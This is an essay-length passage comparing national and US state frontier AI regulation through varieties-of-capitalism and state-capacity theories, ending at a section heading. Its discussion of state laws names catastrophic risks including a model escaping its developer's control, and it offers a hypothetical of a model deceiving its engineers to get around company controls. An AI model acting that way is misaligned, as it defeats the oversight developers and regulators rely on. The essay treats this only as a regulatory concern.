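Bradford groups governments by their aims into three "varieties of digital capitalism", each with its own view of markets, the state and rights. In the market-driven American model, the government trusts companies to innovate and steps in mainly for national security. In the state-driven Chinese model, the government uses technology for economic growth and political control. In the rights-driven European model, regulators protect fundamental rights, democracy and a fair market. Bradford accepts that every government mixes these aims, but expects each to default to its own principles when the aims conflict.

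Bradford's three models account for political purpose, which capacity theory leaves out. They also support rough predictions, for example that Europe will impose binding duties and the United States will impose few. But Bradford drew them from existing digital regulation, so AI rules that resemble earlier internet rules only weakly confirm them.

The labels also fit some AI policies awkwardly. Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, points out that the EU's AI Act sorts AI uses by how much harm they could do, and that Colorado took a similar approach in 2024. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, by contrast, started from a list of rights. The "rights-driven" label therefore describes the purpose of the European law better than its method. Huq also doubts that European rules will become the world's standard, and expects rivalry between the United States and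 China to confine agreement to less important questions.

CERRE's report, by the law professor Pierre Larouche, replaces the three models with a map. The vertical axis shows how much control the state exerts over AI. The horizontal axis shows how far private power is concentrated in a few firms, with dispersed power on the left and concentrated power on the right. This gives four positions:

- weak state control and concentrated private power, which is how many governments see the present situation;
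- strong control and concentrated power, where the state regulates large independent firms;
- strong control and dispersed power, where firms serve the state's aims;
- weak control and dispersed power, where many firms compete and nobody directs the technology.

Larouche places China in the third position and the EU's AI Act in the second, although European competition law also tries to disperse private power. Britain, Japan and other "middle powers" are only slightly above the first position, because they have little control over foreign developers.

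Larouche writes that Bradford's book "already appears dated", largely because the United States has shifted towards the Chinese model under the 2025 AI Action Plan. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, Bradford had instead expected the United States to face a choice between joining forces with the EU and giving way to China's growing influence. Larouche still finds Bradford's description of China accurate and keeps the term "digital empire". A defender of Bradford could reply that the market-driven model always made an exception for national security. But if that exception now covers the whole AI industry, "market-driven" no longer predicts much about that industry.

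CERRE's main addition is private power, which affects whether a government can make developers obey. Its map also allows countries to move. But the vertical axis counts control only where a state is both "willing and able" to exert it, so a capable state that chooses not to regulate gets the same position as a weak state that would like to. On the horizontal axis, Larouche counts private power in China as dispersed, despite the country's very large technology companies, because they are subordinate to the state. China's position on the vertical axis therefore partly determines its position on the horizontal one. The map is useful for describing policies once they exist, but like Bradford's models, it is hard to use for predicting them.

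### What the theories predict

The table lists the predictions from type of economy, state capacity and industrial policy tradition, made without reference to any actual AI rule. The numbers refer to five questions about a rule: (1) is it binding, (2) does it fall on the developer, (3) does it apply before release, (4) who checks compliance, and (5) can anyone stop a model? "**Conflict**" means two reasonable bridging assumptions lead to different answers, and "none" means the theory makes no prediction.

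The conflicts in the last column are between sparing and steering, and the answers depend on how each government usually steers. American and French officials can attach binding conditions to contracts and funding, but withdrawing support would not keep a finished model off the market. Chinese officials can also withhold licences, which would keep it off. Japanese guidance has no legal force, so both assumptions predict that Japan will have no binding duty. Both also predict no binding duty in the Gulf, where governments can instruct companies they own without passing a law. Neither Britain nor the EU has a strong tradition on which to base a prediction.

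The theories give answers for 17 of the table's 105 cells, and some of those answers are conditional. Another 24 cells have conflicting answers, and 64 have none. Only two of the 17 answers concern whether a rule is binding, and none determines whether a rule applies to the developer.

| Jurisdiction | Type of economy | State capacity | Industrial policy tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 **conflict**; 2 **conflict**; 3 none; 4 developers or courts; 5 none | 1–4 none; 5 only under a law | 1–4 **conflict**; 5 no |
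| European Union | 1–5 none (mixed types) | 1–3 none; 4 developers or national authorities; 5 only with members' help | 1–5 none |
| United Kingdom | 1 **conflict**; 2 **conflict**; 3 none; 4 developers or courts; 5 none | 1–4 none; 5 only under a law | 1–5 none |
| China | 1–5 none (not classified) | 1–4 none; 5 yes, even without a law | 1–5 **conflict** |
| France | 1–5 none (ambiguous type) | 1–4 none; 5 only under a law | 1–4 **conflict**; 5 no |
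| Japan | 1 **conflict**; 2 **conflict**; 3 none; 4 industry bodies, but weaker than Germany's; 5 none | 1–4 none; 5 only under a law | 1 no; 2 **conflict**; 3 none; 4 **conflict**; 5 no |
| Gulf states | 1–5 none (not classified) | 1–4 none; 5 yes, even without a law | 1 no; 2–4 **conflict**; 5 yes, for companies the state owns |

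## Do the patterns appear when many countries are compared?

If the type of economy shapes AI rules, its effect should be visible beyond the seven governments considered so far. The most detailed evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who recorded individual legal provisions in twenty jurisdictions between June 8 and July 30, 2026. Most other comparisons use national AI strategies, in which governments set out what they want from AI. Many more countries have strategies, but a government can publish one without changing any law.

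### Legal provisions in twenty jurisdictions

The sample consists of the EU and nineteen countries, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. None of them hosts a frontier developer under the paper's definition, so hosting one cannot explain the differences among them.

Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions in four areas:

- assessing large-scale risks;
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them;
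- prohibiting particular uses, capabilities or outcomes, and watching for breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, which include statutes, guidance, national strategies and bills. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI (GPAI) or a subclass such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to GPAI, such as help with making biological weapons. They excluded defence and national security, court rulings and almost all voluntary industry commitments.

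Most lists of AI laws record only what exists, so a blank could mean that a country has no law or that nobody looked. Schwab and colleagues used the same search terms everywhere and asked outside experts to check each country's results. When a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded a "confirmed absence". They made 205 such records, more than the 80 possible combinations of twenty jurisdictions and four areas, so the total is not a count of gaps in coverage. A confirmed absence is only as reliable as the search behind it. For example, nobody on the team was proficient in German, so the findings on Germany depend partly on AI-assisted translation.

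Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, together more than half. The UK has 12 and South Korea eight. The remaining 21 are from Taiwan, Australia, Singapore, Peru, Canada, India and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection rules.

Schwab and colleagues count ten jurisdictions with no binding provision and name nine of them: France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Israel, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa. The tenth is presumably the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions are those of the free zone. France and Germany are on the list because the count leaves out EU law.

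The number of provisions is a poor measure of strictness. The researchers normally made one record for each section of a document, so a law split into many short sections has a higher count than the same law written in a few long ones. It is safer to compare whether jurisdictions have any binding provision.

Even that is weak evidence about frontier AI, because most binding provisions apply to someone other than the developer. All 12 British provisions come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes a duty on a company for providing a GPAI model. Only the EU and South Korea have written binding duties for model developers. The paper is inconsistent about South Korea. Its abstract credits only the EU with a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings also list Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. Either way,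 Hall and Soskice assign no type to the EU or South Korea, so their theory makes no prediction about the two jurisdictions that matter most here.

The industrial policy theory did make two firm predictions, that Japan and the Gulf states would have no binding duty for developers. This is true of Japan and, at the federal level, of the United Arab Emirates. But eighteen of the twenty jurisdictions have no such duty. Someone who picked two of the twenty at random and predicted that neither had one would be right about four times in five.

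### Legal architecture and national weight

Schwab and colleagues identify six recurring ways of arranging these rules, which they call architectures:

- one general AI statute with further rules made under it (South Korea);
- binding law inherited from the EU, with guidance and strategies added at home (France and Germany);
- many lower-level documents and no general statute (the UK and Australia, with Singapore close to them);
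- a national strategy and a general bill still pending (Kenya, and partly Brazil);
- binding rules for particular sectors and softer guidance for AI in general (Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates);
- a single bill and nothing in force (Chile and Nigeria).

The UK and Australia are both liberal economies, so the similarity in how they regulate AI gives the theory some support. Germany and France regulate AI similarly because both belong to the EU, regardless of how their firms coordinate.

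The theory was clearest about who would check compliance, but the evidence supports it less well here. It suggested that developers or courts would do the checking in liberal economies, and industry bodies in Japan. Schwab and colleagues instead group the UK, Canada and Japan together as countries where the government builds the capacity to test models and developers take part by agreement. However, their study probably missed some industry arrangements because it excluded voluntary commitments.

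A country's overall global influence does not predict its rules well either. The authors scored the nineteen countries out of ten by averaging six sets of indicators, including economic influence, military strength, computing infrastructure and participation in international AI talks. France, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Germany have the highest scores, yet France, Japan and Germany have no binding provisions of their own. Brazil ranks twelfth but has the most binding provisions.

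The nine countries with binding national provisions have an average score of 6.2, compared with 5.6 for the other ten. The difference is small, given that scores range from 3.4 to 8.2. It is also weaker evidence of a pattern because one of the six sets of indicators gives points for general AI legislation, so some difference would be expected anyway. The result does not count against theories of state capacity, though, because the score measures influence more than administrative ability.

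### Three liberal economies against three coordinated ones

Six of the twenty jurisdictions have a clear place in Hall and Soskice's scheme. The UK, Australia and Canada are liberal, and Germany, Japan and Switzerland are coordinated. All three liberal countries have binding provisions of their own, and none of the coordinated ones does.

This is what the formal-law assumption predicts, and the opposite of what the constraint assumption predicts.

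If the type of economy had no effect and chance decided which three of the six countries have binding provisions, the three liberal countries would be chosen one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three countries from six. But the theory supports two opposite predictions, and a perfect split the other way would have supported the constraint assumption. The chance of a perfect split in either direction is one in ten.

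The result also depends heavily on Canada. Schwab and colleagues list it among the countries with binding provisions but do not identify the law. If that entry were a mistake, two countries would have binding provisions, and the chance that both were liberal would be one in five.

Two changes to the coding matter even more: counting only binding duties on model developers, and counting EU law for Germany. The table shows the results, and its last column gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided in the same direction if the type of economy made no difference.

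| What counts as "yes" | Liberal countries | Coordinated countries | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any binding provision of the country's own | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 in 20 |
| Any binding provision, including EU law | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 in 5 |
| A binding developer duty of the country's own | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | no split |
| A binding developer duty, including EU law | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 in 2 |

The liberal countries no longer lead when only binding duties on developers are counted. The British provisions do not apply to developers, Australia's online safety standard applies to whoever supplies an internet service, and Canada has no binding duty on developers. Including EU law makes Germany the only "yes" and reverses the difference. This is consistent with the constraint assumption, but one country is not enough evidence to support it.

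The developer coding is the most relevant to frontier AI, but countries barely differ on it. The right way to treat EU law depends on whether the question is which rules apply in Germany or which rules German institutions produce.

Even with EU law left out, Germany is not an independent case, because its government had little reason to pass a national law on a subject the EU had already covered. Switzerland has a similar problem. Expert reviewers told Schwab and colleagues that the lack of Swiss rules reflects reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. Japan is therefore the only one of the three coordinated countries whose lack of binding law has no obvious connection to the EU.

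### Do similar economies write similar strategies?

Strategies offer a larger sample. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, compared those of 34 countries on six subjects:

- data management;
- algorithmic management, which covers ethics, bias, transparency and trust;
- AI governance;
- skills and research capacity;
- the industries in which the government wants to use AI;
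- public services.

For each subject, they noted which components each country's strategy discussed, formed high, medium and low groups of similar strategies, and put each country in the group its strategy most resembled.

Countries of the same economic type were not grouped together. The United States was in the high group on all six subjects and Canada was in the low group on all six, although both are liberal economies. On AI governance, the subject closest to regulation, each group contained both liberal and coordinated economies. The high group included the United States, the UK and Germany, the medium group included Australia and Sweden, and the low group included Canada, Austria and Japan.

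Only three pairs of countries had identical ratings on all six subjects: Belgium and the UK, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. No pair consists of two liberal or two coordinated economies. Matching on all six is a demanding test, though, because six ratings with three levels each allow 729 combinations, and countries could be very similar without matching exactly.

*How countries write their AI futures*, by Antoine and Chalmers, uses more recent documents from 56 countries. It scores the text of each country's latest strategy on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate, then groups countries with similar scores. The method does not rely on keywords, so two strategies can score similarly even if they use different vocabulary. The following table sorts the countries named in the paper by economic type. It omits those that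 Hall and Soskice do not classify, except China and the Gulf states.

| Cluster | Liberal | Coordinated | State-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, with climate and data | United States, UK, Australia, Ireland | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Sweden | none named |
| Balanced, with ethics and regulation | Canada, New Zealand | Germany | Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced, with economic and public-sector themes | none named | Japan | China |
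| Little emphasis on any theme | none named | Finland | United Arab Emirates |

Four of the six liberal economies are in the growth-oriented cluster, but so are four of the seven coordinated ones, so knowing a country's type barely helps predict whether it is in that cluster. The coordinated economies appear in all four clusters, and the three state-led ones are each in a different cluster.

Antoine and Chalmers present their results as evidence against the familiar division into American, European and Chinese models. Their map doesn't support the two-type theory either. They acknowledge a weakness of the map, which is that a country's position depends on which document represents it. They used the 2025 AI Action Plan for the United States, and they say the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere.

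### Language ties and the limits of strategies

A study from George Mason University found more orderly groups. The researchers used topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together into topics and describes each document as a mixture of those topics. They analysed 54 national plans, according to the Stimson Center. An article published by the OECD lists Ibero-American, EU, East Asian, and Commonwealth and English-speaking clusters. GMU AI Strategies' summary of the 2023 report calls the last a "British influence cluster" led by the UK.

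All six of Hall and Soskice's liberal economies are mainly English-speaking, so this result is consistent with their theory. But the researchers suggest a different cause, which is that governments learn from one another, and colonial and linguistic ties affect whom they learn from. Spain's place in the Latin American cluster supports this explanation, since neither geography nor EU membership would put it there. Officials who share a language can also copy each other's documents more easily, and a method based on vocabulary will detect the shared wording.

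The groups also vary with the method. Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance* describes a topic model of more than 70 national strategies in which EU countries again cluster together, but Antoine and Chalmers found EU members in all four of their clusters.

National AI strategies are a weak guide to law. Denford and colleagues rated Germany high on AI governance and Canada low, yet by Schwab and colleagues' count, Canada has binding provisions of its own and Germany does not. Denford and colleagues call the plans "heavily aspirational". They also place China in the high group for AI governance, while describing it as devoting very little energy to limiting the harms of AI. A strategy can evidently mention every component of good governance without making governance a priority.

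Early national AI strategies would have been particularly poor predictors of later regulation. *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* (Radu, 2021) examined twelve strategies released between 2017 and 2019, including those of the United States, the UK, China, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Most favoured ethical principles over rules, whatever the country's economic system. South Korea has since passed a binding AI statute.

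### Studies that look for causes

Cluster studies can show which countries resemble one another, but they do not measure possible causes. Kumar and colleagues go further and argue that political and economic institutions explain why AI governance differs between regions. They coded 24 policy documents from 2018 to 2025 on four dimensions: the allocation of social risks, regulatory authority, the treatment of labour and the role of ethics in institutions. After converting the codes into indices, they identified five models:

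- rights-based (the EU);
- market-driven (the United States);
- state-centric (China);
- hybrid (Australia, Japan and Singapore);
- developmental (India).

A fair test of their claim would measure institutions and AI policy separately. For instance, researchers could classify each economy using evidence on wage bargaining or company finance, then check the policy documents to see whether the rules follow from the type of economy. The abstract describes only the coding of AI documents, on dimensions the authors chose with their theory in mind. If they also inferred the institutions from those documents, the argument is circular.

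The models are also hard to use as evidence for the two-type theory. Four of the five contain a single government or the EU, so they allow no comparison between similar economies. The fifth, the hybrid model, groups Australia, a liberal economy, with Japan, a coordinated one.

Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance*, measured causes and outcomes separately, at least in part. They asked why some states concentrate AI governance in the central government while others spread it among local governments, companies and other bodies. They compared eight countries (the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia) and considered income per head, research and development capacity, and the level of ethical risk as possible causes.

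Sun and Chen used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. They scored each country's membership in sets such as "high-income states" from 0 to 1, then looked for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome. They found that rich states tend towards decentralised governance when their research capacity is strong and towards central control when it is weak. Ethical risk mattered less than either income or research capacity.

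Eight cases are very few for this purpose, because three conditions that can each be high or low already give eight combinations. Sun and Chen also count open AI models, datasets and developer communities as signs of decentralised governance, but a country with many AI researchers will probably produce more of all three, whatever its government does. Part of the link between research capacity and decentralisation may come from how they measured the two. Decentralisation is also different from strictness, since a central government can issue voluntary guidance and a local one can pass binding law.

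None of these studies estimates the effect of economic type on binding AI law while holding other causes constant, as one would try to do with a regression. The Bennett School's *The politics of AI governance* describes a Cambridge research project that comes closer to the right question. The project examines why some governments turn broad principles into concrete arrangements for regulation and oversight while others do not.

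Even a well-designed regression would have too few countries to work with. Hall and Soskice classify sixteen economies as liberal or coordinated, and eight of them are EU members subject to the same AI Act. The other eight are five liberal economies (the United States, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand) and three coordinated ones (Japan, Switzerland and Norway). If the two groups split perfectly on some rule, chance alone would produce that split only one time in 56, which is stronger evidence than a perfect split of three against three. But the five liberal countries are also the only mainly English-speaking ones, so no statistical method could use these eight cases to separate the influence of economic type from that of a shared language.

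## Do the United States and the United Kingdom, both liberal market economies, regulate alike?

The United States and the United Kingdom, the two liberal market economies among the seven governments, have the same policy on binding safety duties for frontier model developers only if US state law is left out. By early December 2026, neither Congress nor Parliament had passed a law imposing such duties. But California has had one in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

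### Federal policy since 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

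The Trump administration then turned against state rules as well. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund projects there. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order against "onerous and excessive" state AI laws. The quoted phrase comes from *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison of the main statutes by the accounting firm KPMG. But a president cannot override state laws without Congress or the courts, and Congress has not passed the national framework the White House recommended in March 2026. By June, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

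By then the administration wanted some oversight of its own. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, traces the change partly to Mythos, a model that Anthropic developed but considered too dangerous to release publicly. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but cancelled the event, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The rejected draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order that Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

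Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports, including Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), describe this as access before public release. However, the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places the 30 days before the limited release to partners, which may come earlier than the public release. It also states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval.

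The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The criteria look narrow, since they cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify for review. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what officials would do if they found a model dangerous.

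Trump signed another order on September 29, the same day as the industry accord. The order made "super intelligence" the government's term for artificial intelligence (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The safety pledges are in the accord, a separate document (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, officially titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as self-regulation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

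The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

- by December 31, 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

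The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the accord "nonbinding" when it reported the new dates.

Voluntary promises can still have legal effects. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises AI companies to think carefully before making them, and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one might be sued for misleading its customers.

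### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. KPMG thinks only a few companies currently qualify.

These companies must write, publish and carry out a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. The companies must also publish a report on each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months,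 they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Time limit for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time limit if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
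| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Suppose a developer with revenue of $2 billion finds that a model has deceived its engineers to get around the company's controls. The laws list such deception as a critical safety incident. The company would have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, but only 72 hours to tell the authorities in New York and Illinois once those states' laws take effect. If it hid the incident, California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million, which is 0.05 percent of its revenue. The fine alone would not deter a company of that size, but the publicity might.

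Illinois comes closest to requiring a licence. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day. But KPMG's comparison lists no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement works more like registration. Illinois also goes further than the other two laws by requiring an outside auditor to check whether the company has followed its own plan.

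None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk or prescribes a particular test. Each company writes its own plan, and the state can punish it for breaking the plan or making false statements about it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, defends this approach on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. According to a Brookings analysis, much of California's law codifies what major companies already claim to do. The laws are therefore a weak test of whether liberal economies accept constraints on business. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required audits and the ability to shut a model down. He signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

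The three laws are not independent cases either. New York's original bill differed markedly from California's, but an amendment that became law in March 2026 brought the two closely into line. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this an example of the "Sacramento Effect". Illinois then based its law on the other two. Counting them as three separate confirmations of a theory would therefore exaggerate the evidence, much as counting EU law once for France and again for Germany would.

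State laws could still have national influence. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing its law to matter in other countries too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus around published safety plans, with related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, although the federal government has opposed state regulation. The states have also left room for Congress. Developers can meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

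### The proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals would go much further than the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They differ in how they would control developers:

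- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months.

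None of these proposals is law. Their prospects improved in November, when Democrats won at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats by WilmerHale's count. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need some Republican votes there. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need many more Republican votes in both chambers, because an override takes two-thirds of each.

### Britain's unfulfilled promise

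Before winning Britain's 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms, but ministers never introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in September 2026 that a plan for compulsory testing of models before release had also lapsed while Keir Starmer was prime minister.

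Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had led AI policy. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, received a seat at the cabinet table. Science moved to a new business department and digital policy to the culture department. At Labour's autumn conference, Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to develop a global code for AI.

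At the same conference, Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He therefore saw no need for "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Lawyers Breese interviewed thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but the law does not forbid training itself. Copyright is even less useful against models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copyright owners can also license their work to a developer whose model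 is dangerous, so copyright law is a poor substitute for a safety rule.

The government's position had shifted somewhat by October 12, when Narayan (2026) promised in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". Narayan also said that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed inspectors to enforce them. This is an argument for building expert institutions as well as passing laws, and Narayan presented the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, as one such institution.

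The measures announced that day fell well short of a frontier AI law. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. It would also look at the risk of autonomous systems escaping human control. The changes are meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and the government planned to work out the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them". Any new duties might therefore fall on a hospital or power company that uses a model rather than on the company that built it. Narayan told developers not to release systems they could not control, but this request had no legal force.

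*Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), a House of Commons committee report of November 18, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI and called for a regulator. The government does not have to accept the committee's recommendations, but by convention it replies to them.

### The same five questions for both countries

The table compares the positions in early December 2026. It uses California to represent the states because the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

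| Question | US federal government | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule binding? | No | Yes | No, for developers |
| Does it fall on the developer? | Yes, but only voluntarily | Yes | Only through voluntary cooperation |
| Does it apply before release? | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Partly, through reports on internal use | Voluntary testing |
| Who checks compliance? | Federal agencies, and auditors whom developers choose | Developers, with enforcement in court | A public testing institute, by agreement |
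| Can anyone stop a model? | Yes, in at least one case | No power in the frontier law | Only through laws made for other purposes |

The Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, although little in official policy suggests that the federal government would do this. The case contradicts the prediction, based on America's industrial policy tradition, that officials could withhold support from a developer but could not keep a finished model off the market. State capacity theory predicted that Washington could stop a model only under a law, but the Service does not give the legal basis for the suspension, so this prediction cannot be checked.

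Britain's closest equivalent is probably the Online Safety Act, which lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, ask a court to restrict access to an online service that breaks its duties. Such an order could cut British users off from a chatbot that the Act covers. But Ofcom's case would be about whether the service met its duties on illegal and harmful content, and the underlying model would remain available in other countries.

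### What the shared type of economy explains

If only national rules count, both countries fit the constraint assumption that liberal economies avoid binding duties on business. This supports the assumption only weakly, because eighteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no binding developer duty of their own either.

If state laws count too, the two countries differ. California fits the formal-law assumption that liberal economies write duties into statutes and leave enforcement to the courts, but Britain does not. Hall and Soskice give no reason to exclude state laws by limiting the theory to national governments, and California's companies have the same kind of financial markets, labour contracts and courts whichever government regulates them.

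Type of economy gave one clear prediction for both countries, that developers or courts would do the checking. This is right for California. It is only partly right for the US federal government, where companies will hire their own auditors but intelligence officials also test models. It is wrong for Britain, where the main evaluator is a public institute.

The theory is more accurate on a narrower question, how developers deal with governments. American and British developers do so mostly as individual companies, and no trade association negotiates safety standards for all of them. Under California's law each company publishes its own plan, and under the White House accord each will hire its own auditor. British testing also depends on the cooperation of individual developers. Hall and Soskice would expect this in economies with weak business associations. It could also happen because there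 are few enough frontier developers for governments to talk to each one easily.

### Federalism, developers and changes of government

Because the United States is a federal system, its state and national governments can regulate AI differently within the same economy. California's legislature can act when Congress does not, and its frontier AI law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. London is home to Google DeepMind, but its city government has no comparable power to pass statutes.

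Still, federalism lets state politicians regulate but doesn't give them a reason to. All fifty states had the same opportunity, yet AEI's comparison covers only three that have enacted frontier laws. Federalism also doesn't explain why Britain has no such law. A British government with a large majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill it wants, as Labour could after 2024, whereas a bill in Congress can fail at several stages. If ease of legislating determined who regulated first, Britain would have acted before any American government.

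The presence of frontier developers is also a mixed predictor of regulation. At the federal level it seems to have encouraged restraint, since Trump cancelled the May signing to protect the American lead and then cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30. But California, where five of the accord's six signatories have their headquarters, was the first state to impose binding rules on them. Illinois, which has none of the headquarters, passed the strictest of the three laws. This might mean governments are more willing to burden companies based elsewhere, but Illinois also legislated last and could build on the other two laws.

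By that reasoning Britain, which hosts no frontier developer on the usual count, should have found it easy to adopt strict rules. It has more than five times as many people as Illinois, so a small market is not the obstacle. But British ministers may worry about losing access to the best models, a risk that Illinois largely escapes because a developer can delay a product in one foreign country more easily than it can withdraw from one American state. They may also expect American rules to reduce the need for British ones.

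A change of government explains the sharpest reversal, when Trump ended Biden's order on his first day in office. Party also fits the pattern among the states, where Democratic governors signed all three frontier laws. It explains British policy less well. Labour, usually considered the Democrats' nearest British counterpart, won a large majority after promising a law but had not introduced one more than two years later.

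The US and British governments both became more willing to oversee AI developers within a few months of each other in 2026. Neither party nor type of economy explains the shift, because both stayed the same in each country. The US president who had revoked Biden's order and opposed state regulation set up a voluntary testing scheme in June and announced an accord on independent audits in September. In October, the British government moved from dismissing the need for a bill to considering new reporting rules, with the same party in power and the same minister in charge of AI.

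## Do coordinated market economies regulate alike in the European Union and Japan?

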